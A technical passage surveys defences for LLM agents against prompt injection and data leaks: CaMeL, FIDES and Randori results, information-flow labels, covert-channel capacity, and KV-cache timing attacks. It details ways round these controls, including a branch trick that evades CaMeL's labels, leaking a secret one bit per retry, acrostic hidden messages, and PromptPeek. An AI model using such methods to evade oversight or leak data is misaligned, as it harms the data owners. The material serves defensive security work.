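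The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. FIDES also hid results based only on integrity in these runs, so the runs mainly test resistance to injected instructions rather than protection of secrets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes CaMeL, FIDES and Progent as forms of classical integrity protection.

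*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67 percent completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. At one to two seconds per call, reading ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES's questions to the isolated model also add time and tokens, but do not say how much.

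Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with Randori, an agent of their own:

| Banking tasks completed, no attack | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, policy checks | 75.0% | 64.6% |

No attack succeeded in the completed runs of CaMeL with checks, and five succeeded in those without checks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. However, Randori's rules were looser, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planning model may declare chosen data trusted. The confidence intervals are also wide, at about 19 to 27 points either way, because there were only 16 tasks.

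Garby and colleagues also separated the effect of planning first from the effect of labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a call that a plan for the real task would never contain, so it should fail without any label check, while the labels matter in the other 47 pairs.

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. A label can show that the file is untrusted but not whether the bill is real, and the user asked for the payment. The same case came up in CaMeL's own tests, and CaMeL's threat model excludes it.

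Open-ended work seems to be harder for CaMeL. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites results from AgentDyn, a benchmark on which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks. The paper proposes a competing system that learns an agent's normal behaviour from earlier runs. With no hand-written labels, the system blocked 94.3 percent of otherwise successful attacks and allowed about 95 percent of legitimate runs. An attacker who can keep trying may still find one of the attacks it misses, which is Willison's objection to probabilistic defences.

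### When a secret decides what happens next

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but a program can also reveal a secret through its actions. Suppose the assistant files an Alder issue titled "Test" only if Birch's newest customer is Dale. Anyone who sees the issue can learn the customer's name, even though the title contains nothing from Birch. This is called an implicit flow, because the secret affects which branch runs or how many calls the agent makes without appearing in the calls themselves.

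Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES provides explicit secrecy, which means that a secret cannot affect the data written along any one path. The secret may still affect which path the agent takes, and FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak, called an implicit flow. They considered the stronger property, full noninterference, too restrictive because it would in effect forbid every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

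CaMeL catches the simple case by treating everything inside a branch as secret if its condition is secret. Garby and colleagues found that an old trick, which the computer scientist J. S. Fenton described in 1974, gets around this. In the company, the program would look like this:

```
other = True
match = True
if customer == "Dale": other = False
if other: match = False
if match: create_issue("Alder", "Test")
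```

| | Customer is Dale | Customer is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| *other* after the third line | False, secret | True, public |
| *match* after the fourth line | True, public | False, public |
| Alder issue filed | Yes | No |

If the customer is Dale, the program skips the assignment in the fourth line, so the interpreter never marks *match* as secret. The last line then appears to depend only on public data. An honest request would not require CaMeL's planning model to write such a program, but the model might write one if the request was malicious or the model had aims of its own.

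The standard defence is to stop a program when it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. Here the program would stop at the third line if the customer is Dale. But if it was due to file an ordinary issue at the end, the missing issue would show that it had stopped. Most systems accept a leak of one bit per run. CaMeL retries a failed program in a loop outside the interpreter, and each attempt begins with clean labels. A program that tests a different bit on each attempt could therefore leak the twelve-letter name in 60 attempts. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers recognised that errors carry information from one attempt to the next and censor the error messages, but this gives no formal guarantee.

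Tallam and Miller describe three related leaks in CaMeL. A program can run a loop as many times as a secret number, requesting a public web page each time, and the page's owner can count the requests. A program can also reveal something about a secret by failing only when the secret meets some condition, or by waiting for a time that depends on the secret. To limit the leak through loops, they suggest switching automatically to CaMeL's strict mode, in which calls that change something need the user's confirmation or do not run. A request for a web page normally changes nothing, so the company would have to include such requests in the rule. Their other suggestions include capping the number of repetitions, handling success and failure the same way, and padding operations to a constant time. They report no tests of how much these measures would slow an agent or how many tasks they would stop.

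Garby and colleagues' LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents that addresses the leaks through branches and retries. It labels every value and the conversation with the model. A program can let a model read a secret in a copy of the conversation, then discard the copy. The language stops the program if a branch that depends on a secret tries to add to a public conversation. Randori, an agent written in this language, tests and repairs its programs on simulated data before using real data, so the error messages it learns from contain no real secrets.

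The researchers prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs the model writes during a task. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that a program fails to finish with two different secrets. If Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all results the observer can see, then

Δ ≤ (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

If the program gets stuck in 2 percent of runs with one secret and 6 percent with the other, Δ is at most 4 percent. If it always finishes, Δ is zero. The proof assistant Lean checked the theorem, which describes the same interpreter that calls the language model. The theorem covers results but not timing, and it assumes that whoever builds the tools labels their data correctly.

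### Labels that only become more restrictive

During a task, each new source the assistant reads can shorten the list of people allowed to receive its output but never lengthen it. Suppose the assistant reads an Alder issue and a Birch issue while preparing a weekly report. It can then send the report only to Bea, the one person allowed to see both. If it also reads a personnel note that only Cara may see, nobody may receive the report, even if the note contributed nothing to it. This problem is called label creep.

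In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in systems with different numbers of agents, kinds of agent and connections between them. Some designs lost less useful work than others, but none prevented the loss entirely.

One way to reduce it is to keep restricted data out of the main conversation, as FIDES does with variables. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that starts a separate branch of the conversation when needed. The assistant could read the personnel note in such a branch, write a reply to Cara and return to the main conversation, whose label would be unchanged. Anything it brought back from the branch would still carry the note's label. The system cannot undo outside effects, such as an email sent from the branch.

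Another approach is to work out which sources the model actually used. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for a smaller set of documents leading to a similar answer, then has the model write the answer again from those documents alone. The new answer needs only their labels. But the method compares the new answer with one based on all the documents, so the excluded documents can still influence which ones it keeps. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each word of the input affected each word of the output. Such an estimate can be wrong, and the answer would then have too permissive a label.

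### Who may approve a release

Some tasks require sending data to people its label excludes. Declassification deliberately lets specified secret data out, and endorsement lets a program treat specified untrusted data as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) presents both as established ways to complete legitimate work that conservative labels would block. In Randori's tests, removing endorsement lowered task completion from 75 to 62.5 percent with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with MiMo-v2.5. Removing it also blocked the attack with the false bill.

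In the LLMbda calculus, marking data as trusted (endorsing it) cannot weaken the protection of secrets. Otherwise, an agent that endorsed a Birch record could accidentally make it public.

A release policy has to specify what may be released, who may approve it, and where in the system and when the release happens. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each approval to one agent, one destination, an exact text and the current versions of its sources, and the agent can use it only once. Suppose the Birch team's manager approves two sentences about the login fix for Alder's tracker. If the assistant then adds Dale's name, the text no longer matches and the approval does not apply. The manager has to see the text itself, because the assistant might describe it misleadingly. Even if the manager reads the text, a manipulated assistant could spell "Dale" with the first letters of four sentences. A fixed form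 with a few permitted answers would leave less room for hidden messages.

Willison warns that people who are asked to approve every call start approving requests without reading them. *RTBAS* (2025) describes a system that asks only when it cannot establish that a call is safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents an extension of FIDES that takes the policies into account when it plans. Such an agent, told to explain the login fix to the partners, might look for the answer in Alder's own manual and avoid needing approval.

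A language model can also approve releases. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model sees the protected records and the proposed output and replies only "safe" or "blocked", because giving reasons might reveal something about the records. But a manipulated agent may have worded the output to look harmless. *Agent libOS* lets models veto a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve one. This is safer, because a fooled model cannot allow a release that the rules forbid.

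Costa and colleagues' first rule also provides robust declassification, which means that untrusted data must not influence the decision to release a secret. In the company, the employee or manager should start the release, and the assistant should not be able to request one because of a line it read in an outsider's email.

### Choosing between fixed views and labels

The mail agent is the best case for a fixed view. It has no Birch records to reveal, however an attacker manipulates it and whatever branches or loops it runs. The company doesn't have to trace data through a language model or decide who may approve exceptions, and the rules are short enough to check. If the mail agent had Birch's records and relied on labels to keep them secret, a single wrong label could expose them.

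Fixed views suit the internal assistant less well because nobody can list in advance all the ways its job will combine projects. The company could bar it from Birch, or from writing anything that outsiders can read, but either restriction would stop useful work on most days. The company could also run a separate assistant for each combination of projects, but ten confidential projects have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. With labels, the system restricts each task according to what it has read so far, so a task that never reads anything from Birch keeps all its rights.

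A filtered view and labels can also be used together. The view limits what an agent may ever read, and the labels limit where it may send what it has read. The assistant would then start each task with a fresh conversation and lose the right to write to Alder only after reading something about Birch. For this restriction to hold between tasks, the assistant's saved notes must keep their labels. *SPA* (2026) applies labels to agents that keep information from one request to the next.

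## Measuring a leak and limiting its rate

Views and labels protect only the data the company has listed, such as documents, rows and messages. They don't cover the issue counter, the search scores or the response times, and some of the services that produce these have to stay shared. For those services, the company has to find out which parts can carry information from one agent to the other, how fast they can carry it, and what drawbacks slowing them down would have.

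### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) uses a table to search for such parts. Each row is an attribute of a shared resource, such as whether a file is locked, and each column is an operation. The analyst writes R where the operation refers to the attribute, which may affect the operation's outcome, and M where the operation can modify the attribute.

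Here is the table for three of the company's services, with the tracker's original single issue counter and a search engine that also indexes issues:

| Attribute | File a Birch issue | File an Alder issue | Update search index | Search | Send a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker: text of Birch issues | M | | R | (R) | |
| Tracker: issue counter | R, M | R, M | (R) | (R) | |
| Search engine: word counts | | | R, M | R | |
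| Model server: waiting requests | | | | | R, M |

The analyst adds the entries in brackets in a second step. A search refers to the word counts, and an index update refers to the text of Birch issues to modify those counts. A search may therefore depend indirectly on Birch's text, so the analyst adds an R. The analyst repeats this step until no new entries appear. The new R in the first row marks the leak that let the mail agent detect the name "Dale" from a score.

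Only rows with both an R and an M can carry information from one client to another. For each reference in such a row, Kemmerer allows four conclusions:

- The two clients may already communicate by a permitted route, so the channel adds nothing.
- The receiver learns nothing useful.
- The sender and the receiver are the same client.
- There is a potential channel.

The issue counter falls into the last category, because the assistant changes it by filing Birch issues and the mail agent reads it by filing Alder issues. The indirect link from searching to the counter is probably harmless, as long as the index leaves out issue numbers.

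A potential channel becomes a real one only if the sender and receiver can also take turns, as the two agents did by filing issues once a minute. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs a clock, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits. The model server meets both conditions, since a burst of long prompts from the assistant can delay the mail agent's next reply.

The table shows only the attributes that the analyst thought to include. Kemmerer gives the example of a list of programs that have a file open. The list has no maximum length in a written description, but it can fill up in the finished system, and a program that gets the resulting error can learn something about the others. Timing is easy to miss for the same reason. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, says that the method does not work for timing channels,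 but Kemmerer found one with it after adding to the table a clock and an operation for giving up the processor. He claimed only that the method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel.

### Capacity

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information with arbitrarily few errors.

Suppose the agents run scripts that signal through the search engine ten times a second. In each tenth of a second, the assistant's script either runs a heavy search, to send a 1, or does nothing, to send a 0. The mail agent's script times a small search of its own and reads the bit wrongly 10 percent of the time, whichever bit it was. The uncertainty that such errors leave is

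H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the error rate. For 10 percent, H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. Each signal therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the capacity is

10 × (1 − H(0.1)) ≈ 5.3 bits per second

A 256-bit encryption key would take about 48 seconds.

If the assistant sent every bit three times and the mail agent took the majority, the rate would be only 3.3 bits per second, and 2.8 percent of the bits would still be wrong. Better codes spread each bit over many signals and come close to 5.3 bits per second with hardly any errors. An account on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration in which one program typed out whatever somebody had typed into another, with an occasional X where a signal had failed. A colleague pointed out that suitable coding would overcome the noise, and that the programs could signal through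 many other shared resources.

A sender can also leak data faster by using more than two signals. In Kemmerer's example, two programs take turns on a processor that takes a millisecond to switch between them, and the sender varies the length of its turn in steps of a microsecond. With two possible lengths, it can send 998 bits per second. With 256 lengths, each turn carries eight bits and is at most about a quarter of a millisecond longer, so the rate rises to 6,369 bits per second. These figures are upper limits for a machine with no noise and no other programs.

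Evaluators use the same assumption on purpose. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, says that measurements of the maximum rate must leave out noise and other users, because nobody can count on either being there. For a simple channel Gligor gives this estimate:

rate = 1 / (time to set + time to read + 2 × time to switch programs)

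In Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, one program could signal another by filling a shared table of files, and the other could check whether it was full. Setting the signal took 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading it took 12.1, and each of the two switches between programs took 3, which gives 47 bits per second. Another channel used directories, which were much slower to test, and reached about half a bit per second.

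### Advantage

Capacity suits a covert channel, where a sender chooses how to encode the message. A side channel has no sender, and the company wants to know how well an observer can guess a particular fact. Advantage measures this as the probability that the observer says "yes" when the fact is true, minus the probability that the observer says "yes" when it is false. An observer who always says "yes" has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

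Suppose the mail agent guesses from one response time whether a hidden document mentions Dale. It says "yes" 60 percent of the time if one does and 40 percent of the time if none does, so its advantage is 0.2. A signal with this 40 percent error rate has a capacity of only 0.03 bits. If the agent repeats the search 101 times and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, it will say "yes" about 98 percent of the time if a hidden document mentions Dale and 2 percent of the time if none does, which raises its advantage to 0.96. A figure for advantage therefore means little unless the number of observations is also given.

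Δ, the measure in Garby and colleagues' theorem about the LLMbda calculus, equals the largest advantage that any method of guessing can reach. The theorem therefore limits the advantage of any observer.

### Large files and small keys

The same rate can be harmless for one secret and ruinous for another:

| Rate (bits per second) | 256-bit key | 1-gigabyte file | Total in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
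| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2.5 years | 8.6 million bits |
| 5.3 | 48 seconds | 48 years | 459,000 bits |
| 1 | 4.3 minutes | 254 years | 86,400 bits |
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 2,535 years | 8,640 bits |

Gligor compares leaking satellite images with leaking a key. One image has about two million bits, so a channel of 10,000 bits per second can leak up to 18 images an hour. If the application holds 10,000 images, an hour's leak is less than 0.2 percent of the total, and a channel used for that long is likely to attract attention. However, a 64-bit key that stays valid for an eight-hour session leaks in under 11 minutes at only 0.1 bits per second. Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second for a system that uses such keys.

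A key is short, and whoever has it can open everything it protects. An attacker who has learned 216 bits of a 256-bit key can find the rest by having a computer try the remaining possibilities, of which there are about a trillion.

The slow rate protects the large file only if the attacker wants most of it. The internal assistant can read a gigabyte of Birch documents and pick out the name of the largest customer, which fits into 60 bits and takes ten minutes to leak at 0.1 bits per second. A traditional planted program would have needed instructions on where to look, but an agent can work out which sentence matters, so a file's size protects it less against an agent than Gligor's example suggests.

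### The Orange Book's limits

The US Department of Defense published thresholds for such rates in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats three rates as important:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed, and the guideline did not think it appropriate to call a system secure if it leaked as fast as an ordinary device printed.
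- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Many slow channels were deeply embedded in the design of these systems, and removing them would have cost too much performance.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to record the use of the channel wherever possible, so that administrators can notice a serious leak and act on it.

The first threshold depends on equipment that disappeared long ago. Gligor's guide to meeting the criteria says the other two thresholds are "not justified based on any specific policy".

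The Orange Book's limits fit long-running agents badly. At an "acceptable" 1 bit per second, an agent that runs for a day can leak more than 300 keys of 256 bits. Copies of an agent can also leak in parallel. Twenty copies of the mail agent, each using a separate channel of 0.1 bits per second, together receive 2 bits per second. Gligor adds up parallel channels this way, but notes that the Orange Book doesn't require it.

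The company would do better to start from the secret and work backwards:

permitted rate = bits it can afford to lose / time the secret stays useful

If a 256-bit key is valid for 30 days and the company can tolerate leaking 64 bits, all channels together may leak at most one bit about every 11 hours. Hardly any shared service could guarantee a rate that low. It is easier to replace the key every few minutes, or to keep it out of reach of both agents, as Agyn does with separate containers.

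Recording the use of a channel helps less than the guideline implies, because the operations that carry the signal also have innocent uses, and an auditor often cannot tell signaling from ordinary use. According to Gligor, an auditor generally cannot learn from the logs what leaked either, because the sender can encrypt it first. An agent that signals for days does at least leave a longer record than one that needs 48 seconds.

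### Random noise

Randomness works well against some storage channels. Many operating systems number new programs in sequence, so a program can tell from the gap between two numbers how many others have started, just as it could with the tracker's issue counter. Gligor puts the rate of the program-number channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Choosing unused numbers at random can make the rate negligible and adds almost no overhead.

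Random delays do much less for timing channels. Suppose a search takes one millisecond longer when a hidden document matches, and the search engine adds a random delay that typically varies by 10 milliseconds either way. A single response time tells the mail agent almost nothing. But when it averages *n* response times, the variation in the average shrinks to 10/√*n* milliseconds, while the difference of one millisecond remains:

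| Searches averaged | Variation in the average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1 ms | 0.38 |
| 400 | 0.5 ms | 0.68 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 ms | 0.95 |

The figures assume that the delays follow a normal distribution and that the agent knows the typical time in each case, which it could learn by searching for words it has planted itself. If the noise doubles, the agent needs four times as many searches, but every honest client also waits longer.

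Other programs can also add noise. Gligor cites an analysis in which extra programs that interfered at random reduced the rate of typical channels by up to about 75 percent. A 75 percent reduction in the 5.3 bits per second channel would increase the time needed to steal a key from 48 seconds to a little over three minutes. Another method, "fuzzy time", makes the observer's clock unreliable, and reduced a VAX computer's performance by 5 to 6 percent. It would be less useful against the mail agent, which can get the time from the messages it receives.

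Random delays are still useful when the observer gets only a few tries. If the gateway allows the mail agent 20 searches per task and the company deletes the secret the next day, the agent may not collect enough timings to average out the delays.

### Rounding response times

A service can instead hold every reply until one of a few fixed times. If the search engine answers after either 50 or 200 milliseconds, a search that takes 31 milliseconds looks the same as one that takes 32, however often the agent repeats it.

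Köpf and Dürmuth proved in 2009 how little this can leak in one important case. If there are *k* possible response times and the attacker makes *n* observations, the attacker learns at most

*k* log₂(*n* + 1) bits

about the secret. For 1,000 observations and two response times, that is 2 × log₂(1,001), or about 20 bits.

The proof relies on blinding, which some cryptographic services use. Before such a service uses its secret key on a message, it mixes a fresh random number into the message, and afterwards it removes the number's effect from the result. The attacker's choice of message then has no influence on the running time, and for a given key the running times are independent draws from the same distribution. The order of fast and slow replies therefore gives the attacker no information, and the attacker learns only how many there were of each. Each of the *k* counts lies between 0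 and *n*, so there are at most (*n* + 1)ᵏ possible results, and the logarithm of that number is the bound. (With two response times, the second count follows from the first, so the true limit is nearer 10 bits.) *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) later tightened the bounds for blinded systems. It also showed that public-key encryption that meets a standard definition of security still meets it under timing attacks if the service uses both blinding and rounding.

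The company's search engine does not satisfy the condition. The mail agent chooses each search, so it can ask about Dale, then Eden, then 998 other names, and the speed of each reply may answer a different question. This allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of fast and slow replies, so the limit is 1,000 bits instead of 20. The same is true of the covert channel, where the assistant decides which replies will be slow.

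Rounding also makes almost all response times identical if almost every search finishes within 50 milliseconds, whether or not hidden documents match. If every search had the same response time, timing would leak nothing, but every client would have to wait as long as the slowest possible search takes.

Real systems also don't keep to the permitted times exactly. A busy processor might, for instance, release a reply a little after the 50 milliseconds are up. *An Evaluation of Bucketing* reports that the boundaries between the permitted times blur in practice, which weakens the protection, but that the side channel's capacity still falls significantly. Rounding the search engine's reply times doesn't stop a script from timing its own access to the processor's caches. The company would need other measures for that, such as clearing the caches between agents.

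### Predictive mitigation

Fixed response times are hard to choose in advance when a service's speed varies. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a program that adjusts them while the service runs. The program sits between the service and its clients, can be built without knowledge of the service's code, and can meet any chosen limit on leakage if the company accepts enough delay.

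For the mail agent's searches, it could work like this:

1. The mitigator predicts that every search will take 64 milliseconds.
2. If a result is ready after 20 milliseconds, the mitigator holds it until 64. The agent learns only that the prediction was right.
3. One search takes 90 milliseconds, so the prediction fails. The agent sees this and learns something.
4. From then on the mitigator predicts 128 milliseconds. If that fails too, it predicts 256, and so on.

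The prediction doubles after each failure, so it cannot fail often. If the service abandons any search after five minutes, the prediction doubles at most 13 times, whether the agent runs a thousand searches or a million. Each failure can happen at any of *M* searches, so it reveals roughly log₂ *M* bits.

The disadvantage is that one slow search delays all later ones. Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, therefore make separate predictions for different types of request. As long as a type has failed only a few times, the failures of other types do not slow it down. After it has used up this allowance, its prediction depends on the failures of all types together. The total leak is at most

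log₂(*M* + 1) × ((*R* − 1)(*l* + 1) + log₂(*T* + 1) + 1) bits

where *M* is the number of requests, *R* the number of types, *l* the allowance, and *T* the longest time a request may take.

They tested this on a web page that needs 49 requests to load, with an allowance of five. Grouping requests by host gave two types, and the page took almost three times as long to load. With seven types, based on the host and the kind of file, it took about 30 percent longer, and the leak stayed below 850 bits for 100,000 requests. Giving each of the 49 addresses its own type was no faster and raised the upper bound on the leak to several thousand bits.

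A leak of 850 bits is still enough to reveal three 256-bit keys. But 850 bits is an upper limit on everything the timing could reveal, and most of that might concern network conditions rather than a key. For agents that run for days, the limit's slow growth matters more than its size. Doubling the number of requests raises the limit by about 6 percent, whereas a fixed-rate channel leaks twice as much in twice the time.

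The limit also holds when someone deliberately influences the delays, so it covers the covert channel, which Köpf and Dürmuth's bound does not. But the predictions must depend only on information the observer is allowed to have. If the mitigator raised its prediction for the mail agent because the assistant's searches were slow, the new delay would carry information about the assistant's work.

### The two-world test

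Cock, Ge and colleagues, who collected 2,000 hours of observations on a formally verified operating-system kernel, write that well-designed kernels can provably eliminate storage channels, while timing channels are still beyond formal analysis and have to be measured. The company can measure its own with a practical version of Goguen and Meseguer's definition, which compares a system's output with and without the protected commands:

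1. Set up two copies of the system that differ only in the secret. In one, a Birch contract names Dale. In the other, the same contract names a made-up company with a name of the same length.
2. Run the same requests from the mail agent in both, in random order, so that a busy hour doesn't affect one copy more than the other.
3. Record everything the agent receives, including the order of results, the errors and the response times.
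4. Use half of the runs to find the best rule for guessing which copy produced a record.
5. Apply the rule to the other half and calculate its advantage.

Wang and colleagues' attack on GitHub was in effect a test of this kind, and its perfect score corresponds to an advantage of 1. Espiritu and Cash's two changes to PostgreSQL reduced the attacker's advantage from 1 to about 0.

Suppose the company's rule outputs "Dale" in 530 of 1,000 runs with the contract and in 490 of 1,000 without it. The advantage is 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.08, so the company can't rule out a leak. If the true advantage were 0.08, a mail agent that repeated the requests 1,000 times could reach an advantage of about 0.99. Each run should therefore last as long as the longest period the agent could observe in real use, which may be weeks of requests for an agent with a permanent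 job.

To test for a covert channel, the company changes the assistant's behaviour instead of the contract. In one copy the assistant puts as much load on the shared service as its permissions allow, and in the other it does nothing.

A high advantage demonstrates a leak, but a low one shows little leakage only for the secrets, requests and guessing rules that the company tried. Someone who tested the search engine only with whole words would have missed the attack that recovers a password letter by letter. To find such leaks, the company can use each potential channel in the matrix to choose a pair of copies to compare.

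## Timing leaks from shared model caches

The resource matrix listed only one attribute of the model server, its waiting requests. It should also include the server's cache, because most model servers keep the results of earlier computations and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. If both agents share a cache, the mail agent can find out whether the internal assistant has recently sent a particular text.

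### Why a repeated opening saves time

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing the first token of a reply, it must process the whole prompt. For each token, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process every later token. The KV cache stores these lists. They depend only on the token and the text before it, so when a later request begins with the same tokens, the model can reuse the stored lists up to the first token that differs.

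*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that caching a prompt's repeated 2,119-token opening cut the time to the first output token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. With a 1,447-token opening, the time fell from 104 to 39 milliseconds. A different model server on a laptop showed a similar gap, so the effect doesn't depend on one program.

vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. It finds each block by a hash, a short code computed from the block's own tokens and the hash of the block before it:

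*h*₁ = H(block 1), *h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*)

Suppose both agents write renewal letters from the same template. The prompt begins "Write a renewal letter for", followed by the customer's name and about 1,000 tokens of fixed instructions. The name is in the first block, so the hashes of all 64 blocks depend on it. If the assistant has just written to Dale and the mail agent sends a request with Dale's name, the request matches all 64 blocks and starts sooner than one naming a company nobody has written to, which matches none.

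To try this, the mail agent must control its prompt from the first token, for example by calling the model server from a script. If a platform puts a different opening before each agent's text, nothing after that opening can match another agent's cached prompt. Addagada points out that a client identifier near the start of every prompt already separates clients almost completely, but also ends all cache reuse between them.

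Blocks make it hard to recover text that an attacker knows nothing about. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an unknown block has about 10⁸³ possible contents. But an eight-digit account number in a known template has only 100 million possible values, and checking one particular number takes a single request, as does checking the name of one of Birch's customers.

Each guess also adds its text to the cache. If the mail agent asks about Dale twice, the second request will match the first whether or not the assistant ever mentioned Dale. The mail agent therefore can't average many timings for the same name, as it could with search times, unless it waits for the text to expire and the assistant sends it again.

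### Attacks, audits and the providers' rules

The PromptPeek attack (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recovers another user's prompt one token at a time. It works on servers that handle requests with the longest cache match first. The attacker sends guesses among filler requests and watches the order of the replies. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives PromptPeek's reported success rates as 99 percent for user inputs, 98 percent for templates and 95 percent for whole prompts. The attack needed 148 to 306 requests per token, so a 100-token prompt would take roughly 15,000 to 31,000 requests.

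An outsider can also test a commercial service for a shared cache without attacking anyone. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the times to the first token for prompts that should and should not have been cached, using 250 samples per test. A difference too large to be chance shows that the service reuses earlier work, and sending the prompts from different accounts shows how widely it shares that work. The evidence was weaker with shorter prompts and shorter matches, so a test with short prompts could miss a shared cache.

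Commercial services now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account, as Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go*. The documentation for vLLM and for Fireworks, a model-hosting company, gives timing attacks as the reason. Providers keep cached text for about five minutes to 24 hours. A company running untrusted agents has to check which boundary its provider uses, because two agents in separate workspaces still share a cache if the provider separates caches only by organisation.

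### A salt for each client

A company that runs its own server can separate its agents with a salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block. In Addagada's version, called KVGov, the server derives the salt from a secret key *K* and the client's identity, using the HMAC function described earlier for macaroons:

*s* = HMAC(*K*, "mail agent"), *h*₁ = H(*s*, block 1)

Every later hash depends on *h*₁, so one salt changes every hash in the chain. The mail agent's request about Dale now misses the assistant's cached blocks even if the text is identical. Computing the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request.

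With a separate cache for each user, clients can reuse their own earlier text but not other users' text. How much reuse is lost depends on the workload. Chu and colleagues found that in a collection of long chats, reuse within a user's own requests was 31 percent and reuse between users was 9 percent. In a collection of separate tasks, the figures were 0 and 63 percent. Separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2 to 9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8 to 39 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one.

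With only two agents, the company would lose much less. If both start with the same 2,000-token style guide, each has to process it once and can then reuse its own copy until that expires. The company pays for one extra computation per expiry and the memory for a second copy. A public service loses more, because many of its customers may send requests so rarely that their copies expire before they can be reused.

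Some services also store finished answers and return them to anyone who asks a similar enough question. They match questions by comparing embeddings instead of hashes, so adding a salt does not keep similar questions from matching. Addagada recommends a separate index for each client in these caches, as with document search.

### When one account serves many agents

As with a shared service account, a model provider can separate clients only if it can tell them apart. If the company rents its model and both agents use the company's account, the provider treats them as one customer and lets them share a cache. The mail agent can then test for the assistant's text as if there were no salts.

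Resellers have the same problem on a larger scale. Sun and Xiao observed relay services that send many customers' requests to a provider under a single identity. Those customers may never learn that they share a cache.

Sun and Xiao recommend that the program that can identify the boundary include it in each request. In the company, the gateway could put the caller's verified name into the salt. As with the caller's name in a tool call, the agent must not be able to choose the salt. If the provider doesn't accept a salt, the company can give each agent its own account or workspace, depending on which of these the provider uses to separate caches.

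Separating the cache by agent may be too coarse. The internal assistant works for employees with and without access to Birch, and an employee who can send it exact prompts might use response times to test whether a colleague's text is cached. Including the employee's name in the salt prevents this but further reduces cache reuse.

### Four attempts to keep some sharing

Several research designs try to recover the lost speed by letting clients share text that seems harmless, or by hiding the matches.

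SafeKV, the system by Chu and colleagues, makes every new block private and then checks whether it can be shared. It uses simple patterns to find items such as email addresses and project codes. A small language model checks for what the patterns miss, and the main model decides cases where the small model has low confidence. The checks run in the background, so they delay sharing but not replies. The small model was about 97 percent accurate on ordinary prompts but only about 50 percent accurate on longer ones with more context. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 90 percent on the longer prompts, but it checks them only if the small model reports low confidence.

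SafeKV also makes a shared block private again if its pattern of use looks like an attack. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger inconsistently, once as a rise in the number of different users per hit and once as a fall. The larger difficulty for the company is that the checks mainly screen for personal data, whereas "Dale" in a renewal letter is confidential only because of the project it belongs to.

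KVGov proposes leaving a common opening unsalted and adding the salt where the private text begins, which loses less time than salting from the first block. Addagada estimates that with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this keeps 93 percent of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, it keeps 63 percent. Nobody has measured this version, and current servers have no setting for the position of the salt. In the renewal letters, the name comes before the instructions, so the company would have to move the name to the end before there was much to share. An attacker could also still test whether an unsalted opening is in the cache. If only Birch's staff use a particular template, a match shows that somebody is working on Birch.

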